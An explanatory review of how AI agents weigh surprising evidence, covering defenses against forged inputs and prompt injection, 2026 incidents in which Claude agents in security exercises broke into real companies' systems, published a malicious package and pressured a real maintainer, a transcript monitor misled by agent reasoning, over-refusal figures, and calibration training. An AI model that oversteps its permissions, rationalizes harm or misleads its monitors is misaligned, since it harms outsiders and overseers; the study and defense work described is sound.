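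*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into accepted facts, pending claims, and a history that includes rejected claims. For each new claim, a model chooses whether to add it, revise an old record, ignore it, reject it or defer it. Rejecting and deferring both leave the accepted facts unchanged, but only deferring keeps the claim open for later evidence.

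Models still make many mistakes with this scheme. Xiao and colleagues tested six methods, all using the same model with 8 billion parameters. Between 25% and 34% of the records the methods wrote as accepted facts should not have been there. The best method, the researchers' own, left the whole memory in exactly the right state after 66% of updates.

In *LEDGER* (2026), the model only proposes claims, and the system uses fixed rules to choose between conflicting values, based on how far the operator trusts each source. The system also rejects a claim if its value doesn't appear in the source, which would catch a mistyped account number. This check would miss a forged invoice, because the forger's account number does appear in it, so protection against forgery depends on the ranking of sources.

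Always accepting the newest claim would not work either. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that two claims that seem to conflict may both be true in different contexts. For example, a supplier may use one account for dollars and another for euros. *MoM* (2026) stores an unresolved conflict as a separate state and keeps replaced values, so the agent can recover from a mistaken update.

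Summaries can undo these precautions. If the agent shortens its notes to "supplier 4471 moved to the account ending in 7842", it will later read a pending claim as a fact. Each summary should keep the claim's status, and the payment software should read only accepted accounts.

### Limiting the harm from a wrong conclusion

Some designs protect the company even if the agent believes the forger. The simplest is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The company could let the agent pay accounts that an employee has approved, but not approve accounts itself. A fooled agent could then request a change but not send the money. Qu and colleagues describe Progent, a system that checks every tool call against written policies of this kind. They warn that writing policies for each tool becomes impractical when an agent uses many tools from outside developers.

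CaMeL, a 2025 design, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an instruction hidden in that data can't add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "open the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in our file, pay". Another model reads the invoice and fills in the amount, but can't use tools that take action. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can block forbidden uses, such as paying an account number that came from an email.

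This protection costs completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with and without CaMeL in each agent.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

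The average loss was 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the agent learned partway through that it needed a step the plan didn't include. The researchers had switched off the rules about which values may go where, so the figures leave out any further loss those rules might cause.

In a separate test with hidden instructions, CaMeL lowered the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. A version of CaMeL that sends such text through a separate channel stopped them all. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, though stronger attacks might have succeeded.

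The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. The design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked, but 28% with only one attempt. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

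A fixed plan doesn't protect the agent from false beliefs. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Similarly, if a plan says "if the supplier has changed banks, pay the new account", a forger can trigger that step by faking a change of banks. Qu and colleagues also conclude that CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes, but that false content can still distort the agent's judgment.

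Fixed plans can also fail when nobody is attacking, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need secure ways to change them. *Trident* (2026) addresses tasks in which the payee and amount arrive in an email. Its permissions can change during the task, but only when a trusted event fills in a template that someone verified beforehand. For the invoice, that event could be an employee's confirmation of the new account.

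### Whether constant checking makes an agent useless

An agent that questions everything would be of little use, and some models are too cautious. In the test with hidden instructions, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the well-known test environment with attacks, so the refusal rate may be lower in ordinary work.

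Too little caution seems to be the more common problem. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask. The models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, as it does in the invoice case, and got both tasks right in only 28% of those pairs. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then claimed that they hadn't. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) likewise found that ten models tended to answer too early instead of asking.

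A few good questions provide most of the benefit of asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang et al., 2026) limited eight models to one to three questions per customer-service task. The limit reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions.

Approval requests are harder to limit. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model through a gate that asks for approval before risky actions. The gate would have interrupted each harmless run 1.57 times on average. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have asked almost as often but caught only 18 of the 29 harmful actions that the gate caught. The gate's whole advantage came from treating web browsing as a possible way for data to leak.

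An agent can make fewer checks by reserving them for high-stakes surprises. With the illustrative rates used so far, 73 of 1,000 invoices would show a different account number, and 5 of those would be forged. If each invoice were for $10,000, phoning about all 73 would cost $1,460 and prevent an expected loss of $49,000. Phoning about all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and catch no more forgeries, because every forged invoice in this example has a different account number.

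## Four incidents in which agents took the real internet for part of an exercise

In 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises because they took those systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. AI companies run such exercises before they release a model, to measure how well it can attack computer systems.

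Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products.

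Anthropic began searching its old records after OpenAI reported in July that its own models had escaped a test environment. The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed some that had internet access, and the fourth incident turned up among those. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

| Model | How the exercise went wrong | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
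| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag on its target, then found a real company with almost the same name | It downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that the fictional company installs a software package that didn't exist yet | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one security company's leaked credentials to enter a database |
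| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by mistake | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

### "This is staged" as a further explanation

The agents believed that they couldn't reach the internet, then observed something that looked like it. Either the instructions were wrong, or the designers of the exercise had built an imitation. The second explanation resembles manipulation, because someone would have produced the observation on purpose. But the agent's own operator would have produced it for a legitimate test, so an agent that accepts this explanation has no reason to become more careful. It may even become less careful, because breaking into an imitation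 harms nobody.

Staging was a sensible first guess, because the operator had said that everything was simulated and exercises often include realistic details. Suppose an agent starts with a 95% probability of staging. If it then observes something ten times as likely on the real internet as in an imitation, the probability that the internet is real rises from 5% to 34%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to 84%. These numbers are invented, but an agent that makes hundreds of observations should be able to overcome a strong starting belief.

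Mythos 5 came close to the right answer at action 81 of nearly 1,900. It remarked that an anti-bot check "smells like the REAL internet", and then that publishing the package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet wasn't real because it didn't recognize the certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites) and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct. Mythos 5 mistook signs of real change for a set-up, as Gemini 3 had done with the year 2025.

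Mythos 5 persisted in the mistake because it interpreted later evidence as part of the staging. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors. When it found many real internet addresses, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. No observation can distinguish a perfect imitation of the internet from the real one, so the agent has to compare how often each situation arises. Testers surely leave a connection open by mistake more often than they copy the whole internet.

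### The same outputs, alone and in context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence by showing fresh instances of the model each tool output from the run, without the earlier context, and asking whether the output suggested a real or a simulated system. It then compared their answers with what the model had written during the run. It did the same for the part of the research model's run in which that model debated whether the internet was real.

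| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances judged the output a sign of a real system | 79% | 66% |
| The original run treated it as a sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| The original run treated it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| The original run called it ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| The original run took no position | 27% | 7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original runs. The fresh instances had to answer a direct question, while the agents were busy with a task and often had no reason to comment. The fresh instances also hadn't read the statement that everything was simulated. Still, of the outputs on which Mythos 5 took a position, it read fewer than 2% as real. The two models' figures are also hard to compare, because Mythos 5 hardly debated the question, while the research model's figures come from a period when it did little but debate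 it.

The research model used about 50,000 tokens on that debate and ran its own tests. Some results pointed to the real internet, such as a certificate that exactly matched a genuine one. Others seemed to point to a replica. A public file store that should have existed was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

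Mythos 5 also became less likely over the run to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic measured this by stopping the recorded run at many points and asking the model whether they might. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the package came out, around action 1,400.

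When a run's history grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, which may explain part of the change. After the first summary the share fell to nearly zero, and after the second it jumped to about 40%. Since a new summary adds no evidence about the outside world, the model's answers must have depended partly on how the summary described the situation.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

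In one replay from action 81, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. More generally, when the model had stated some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Even the lower number didn't justify going ahead when the agent had only a flag to gain. If attacking a real company would do $100,000 of damage, a 5% chance that the company is real means an expected loss of $5,000, and a 1% chance still means $1,000.

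Mythos 5's reasoning also misled another Claude model, which Anthropic uses to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw them without the reasoning, but only about 1% when it saw both, because it then treated everything as simulated. A reviewer should therefore read the tool outputs before the agent's explanation of them.

### Doubts that did not change the action

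Anthropic also edited the recorded runs and had the models continue from the edited versions, while another Claude model made up the results of their tool calls. In one experiment, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless".

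A blunter message worked better. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, though, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Another experiment tested whether the model simply kept doing what it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read this message immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45%, and with three in 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. The other two models that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern. Software that runs an agent could therefore repeat the limits of the task before every action that affects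 the outside world, instead of stating them only once at the start.

The research model ended its attack on its own when it recognized the name of a real company. But in replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if a model that has dismissed its doubts once keeps dismissing them, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

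The evidence did affect the research model, which never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The model always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning for it with a statement that the situation was real, so its difficulty was in reaching that conclusion from the evidence.

In a separate test, Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

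### A real target and an assumed permission

Opus 4.7's reasoning described the company's website as real, and when Anthropic asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. It assumed the company had an arrangement with the organizers, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

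The model hardly examined this assumption. In replays of the key moments, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. When asked how likely each possibility was, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that it was attacking a real company with no connection to the exercise.

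Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference, as expected, but evidence about permission changed what the model did. The table shows what it did in replays after Anthropic changed what it read.

| Added to the transcript | Only read public pages or user data | Scanned the site, tried to bypass its login or changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
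| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

An agent in this position has to determine whether the target is real and whether it has permission to interact with the target. Evidence about one question may not help with the other. For example, a registration record shows that a company exists, but not that it agreed to be attacked.

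The early version of Opus 4.6 is the only one of the four that correctly diagnosed an error of its own. It had given its target a network address that another machine was already using, so it could no longer reach the target. It recognized that this had made the task impossible and tried to end the run. The command to end it didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and seven later attempts to give up also failed.

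The model then explored its surroundings, got into an outsider's machine and assumed the machine was part of the exercise. It never described the environment as simulated. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1%. It did not ask in any step whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others because it discovered the incident later and the model involved is an early version of an older model.

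A working way to end the task might have prevented the harm here. Anthropic tested this by changing the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target had gone down, the model always gave up within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. An agent is apparently more willing to stop before it has formed a theory that justifies continuing.

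### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what their developers intend). It wrote that the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulations. It also noted, with caution, that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

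By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and described two problems: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

The July explanation accounts for where the models started, but not for why fresh instances read the same outputs so differently or why Mythos 5 went ahead just as often after its doubts had grown. It also relied on the research model's decision to stop, which the replays later showed was rare. The September explanation fits these results better, at least for Mythos 5 and the research model. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it read the evidence about its target correctly and mainly failed to check whether it had permission.

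It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew the environment was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions for which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. It found an internal signal that the environment was real in 44 of them. But the tool's sentences can be made up, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive. It found no sign that the model was deliberately misleading anyone, and it could not trace the bias to a single cause in training.

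The other methods have weaknesses too. A model doesn't always write down what drives its actions, and Anthropic found that slightly rewording a question changed the answers. The replays began in the middle of a run, so a model may have continued misbehaving partly because the transcript already contained misbehaviour. Language models classified most of the results, and people couldn't check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions, such as replays with and without a reminder, more than any single percentage.

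### Outside investigations

Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It signed an agreement for METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR has apparently not published its findings yet. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is not a substitute for them, because it is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

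The best outside evidence comes from a fifth incident, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called real people "personas".

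In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from its answers. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which supposedly marked the maintainer as a planted target. Human programmers use such assistants all the time, so the file is weak evidence either way. The model cited the 2026 date in 12% of its answers, though the model itself had come out in June 2026.

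Other arguments were circular. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that an exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 21%, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake when it found a company with the right name, because it had been looking for anything that belonged to the fictional company. In about 1% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that separate websites agreeing on the date was a sign of a good simulation, although one would expect the same agreement on the real internet.

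All 15 kinds of argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning should produce some mistakes in both directions. When every mistake favours the conclusion that lets the agent continue, the agent or its supervisor has reason to suspect bias before checking any of the arguments.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added up to 16 statements to Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work, each saying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these statements, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said,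 if asked, that an attack would harm real people. For the two GPT models, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

In Anthropic's experiment, a single plain statement that the host was real was enough to stop the upload. The two results may differ because of where the statements appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while the institute put its statements in a long summary, and the model then worked for many more turns. That explanation would fit the way the scope reminder's effect faded, but neither group compared the two placements.

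## Training an agent to attribute surprise correctly

Training can change how an agent responds to surprises, but it can also replace one mistake with another. If every training document that contradicts the agent is false, the agent can get a perfect score by rejecting all contradictions, and it will then reject true updates too. An agent trained only on genuine documents can get a perfect score by believing whatever it reads, and it will then believe forgeries.

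### Why one-sided training fails

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had language models debate trivia questions and collected cases where a model should have kept its answer and cases where it should have changed it. They trained one version of each model only to resist persuasion, one only to accept it, and one on an equal mix of both. The other speaker argued against a correct answer in half of the test questions and against a wrong answer in the other half. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

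| Training | Right answer when the other speaker was wrong | Right answer when the other speaker was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| Accept only | 28% | 57% | 43% |
| Resist only | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% |

Accept-only training changed little here because the model already gave in easily. In a separate test on a larger model, the same training increased how often that model adopted misinformation from 61% to 86%.

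The balanced model seemed to decide by plausibility. The probabilities it gave its own answer and the proposed one were enough to predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. Judging by plausibility works for trivia, where the answers rarely change, but it is a poor guide to recent events because outdated answers can seem plausible too.

Later work confirmed that models need to learn both to resist misleading arguments and to accept correct ones. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that after three rounds of argument, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its correct answers to knowledge questions and 99% of its wrong ones, so it nearly always gave in, whether or not the argument was right. Training on both kinds of argument raised its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses separate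 rewards for ignoring pressure and for responding to evidence, since a model can fail at either one.

In these debates, a model might still learn to recognize misleading arguments by their wording. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, ruled this out by having a user disagree with the model in the same way each time and changing only how reliable the user was described as being in the prompt. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted new phrasings, but it updated on real evidence just 1% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) taught both resistance and updating only when the examples explicitly covered both.

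The same problem affects what agents do. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to refuse to act on 249 false notices and to follow 249 genuine ones. They trained other copies on genuine notices only. They then tested all the models on 204 real scam messages and false claims, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Model and training | Acted on false messages | Acted correctly on genuine requests |
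|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 78% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine notices only | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds | 27% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 87% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B, genuine notices only | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, both kinds | 16% | 84% |

Training on genuine notices alone therefore made the models more likely to obey false ones. Paired training helped a great deal, though Gemma also began to refuse some legitimate work. In these tests, the models had to rate each message's credibility before acting. Without that step, Llama with paired training still acted on 71% of the false messages and Gemma on 44%, and Llama's rate varied widely between training runs.

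An agent can also recognize that a message is suspect and still act on it. Before any training, the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Training should therefore reward the right action as well as the right attribution.

Even a prompt that only warns about manipulation can make a model trust true claims less. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a prompt to teach models the persuasion tactics common in misinformation. This alone helped GPT-4o-mini, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash trust true claims about recent events less, without lowering its trust in false ones. Adding a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false reversed the effect.

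### Matched sets of three

These studies trained models to tell good information from bad, but a surprise can also have a third cause, the agent's own error. The design proposed below therefore extends their pairs to sets of three. The agent sees the same contradiction in all three cases, and whoever built the set knows the cause in each.

| | Real change | Own error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
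| What the agent sees first | An invoice with a new account number | The same invoice | The same invoice |
| The agent's record | Correct until March | Copied from another supplier's file | Still correct |
| Earlier payments | Arrived | Went to the wrong company | Arrived |
| Call to the number on file | Supplier confirms the new account | Supplier confirms the new account | Supplier denies it |
| Right response | Enter the new account from March | Correct the record and trace the payments | Keep the old account and report the forgery |

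The invoice is identical in all three cases, so the agent can't learn to recognize a forgery by its style and has to run the checks. In some sets, nobody should answer the phone, so that the agent also learns to leave the question open.

A fictional company is easiest to use because the builder controls all the facts. Public facts are more realistic. With these, the real change can be an event from after the model's training cutoff, such as a new head of government, and the forgery can announce an appointment that never happened. The two documents will then name different people, so they should match in length, tone and plausibility. Their dates should also be similar, or the agent may learn to treat every recent date as a sign of forgery.

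The simplest way to plant an error is to put a wrong account number in the agent's notes and leave the original document in its files. Researchers can also plant a false belief in the model itself by fine-tuning it on many invented documents that treat the belief as true, but this is riskier. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that this training also makes models believe in unrelated fictional things, a side effect it calls reality drift, which would make an agent a poor judge of forgeries. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

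Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift by training a version of the model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, then adding the resulting changes to the finished model. With this method, the Tyrell Corporation's chance rose only to 18%. There may be other side effects, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. For most sets, a wrong note is the safer choice.

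Sets of three can also teach the agent the wrong base rates. If each cause appears equally often, the agent learns that a third of all mismatches are forgeries. In the invoice example, it would then take a different account number and a demand to pay today without phoning to mean a 93% probability of forgery, although the rates in that example give 65%. It would accuse too many honest suppliers. Each scenario should therefore state how common each cause is. The builders should vary these rates and choose cases to match, so that the agent learns to use the rates it is given.

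### Repeated attacks in the training data

The forgeries also need to differ in method, and adding more of them doesn't guarantee this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with prompt injections in *PIPETTE*. They attacked two small models with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and collected every attack that worked. PISmith found more. They then trained copies of each model on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks with three new kinds of attack. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

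| Model and training method | Attacks collected (PISmith / RL-Hammer) | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 / 4,282 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct runs | 7,132 / 4,282 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 / 1,671 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct runs | 1,783 / 1,671 | 8 | 6 |

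The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, but only the first difference was more than two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size. Agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack than those trained on the smaller one, but not necessarily easier than untrained agents. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. So the study is better evidence that a larger collection may not help than that it does harm.

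He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its own check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this, the researchers sorted the attacks by method and measured how well the methods found so far explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. Because both scores levelled off, the levelling off doesn't fully explain why one collection was worse than the other.

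PIPETTE, their own system, gives its attack tool an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − share explained by known methods)

A successful attack earns a bonus of 0.8 if known methods explain only 20% of it, and no bonus if they explain it completely. PIPETTE's score rose to about 0.6. After the full PIPETTE training, attackers who could keep revising their injections hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way.

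A thousand forged invoices that differ only in the supplier's name would teach an agent to recognize only one kind of forgery. Some forgeries should cite a merger as the reason for the change, some should cite an old typing mistake, and some should claim that a colleague has already approved it. Genuine notices should include the same claims, or the agent will learn that any mention of a merger means fraud.

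### Rewarding honest probabilities

In many cases, the evidence leaves more than one explanation open, so training should reward an agent for stating honest probabilities. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the truth is known. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually hold. The Brier loss is a proper rule, and for three explanations it is

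loss = (q₁ − o₁)² + (q₂ − o₂)² + (q₃ − o₃)²

where each q is a stated probability and each o is 1 for the true explanation and 0 for the others. Suppose the true chances are 60% for real change, 30% for own error and 10% for manipulation.

| Stated probabilities | Loss if real change | Loss if own error | Loss if manipulation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
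| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The expected loss equals 0.54 plus the sum of the squared differences between the stated and true chances. For the agent that claims certainty, that sum is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The honest report has no such differences, so no dishonest report can do better.

Some natural-looking rewards lack this property. If the reward were the probability the agent gave to the true explanation, the agent would average 0.46 by reporting its actual probabilities and 0.60 by claiming certainty in the most likely explanation, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

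The Brier loss also rewards useful tests. In the invoice example, an honest agent that assigns probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65% to the three explanations has an expected loss of 0.49. If it phones the supplier before answering, its expected loss falls to 0.12.

### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Most experiments with such rewards train a model to give one answer and its confidence in that answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

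reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a probability p of being right, and says so, expects a reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it would expect −p(1 − p), and could reach the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

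The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions, often with some of the supporting text removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
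| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on similar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward halved the original error to 21 percentage points, which is still large. An agent that learned calibration on invoices might therefore be poorly calibrated about software updates.

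The weight of the calibration term also matters. If it counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, proved which rewards avoid this incentive and found that models exploit the flawed ones in practice. An agent that must give a probability for each of three fixed explanations can't switch to an easier answer, so the Brier loss alone is enough.

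Other researchers have varied the method. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward for answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold, then averages that reward over all thresholds, which again gives a Brier-type reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) come closest to three-way attribution. They trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible answers with a probability for each. On medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained to give one. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, which matters if an agent has to act on one explanation.

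All these experiments used fixed sets of questions, whereas forgers adapt.

### Training a model to accept a blocker

An agent may also distort its evidence because accepting the truth would mean abandoning its task. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic examined whether training could reduce this biased reasoning. In some training environments, the company makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate blocker, such as a permission the model lacks. It rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the blocker.

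Anthropic compared three versions of Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios, with five runs each. Another model scored the runs for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. A version from midway through training had a median score of 6. Training it further with more of these environments lowered the median to 2, while training it further without them, which produced the released Mythos 5, lowered it to 4. The fairest estimate of the extra environments' effect is therefore the two-point difference between the later versions. Some of that difference may be due to the released version's rewards, which also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

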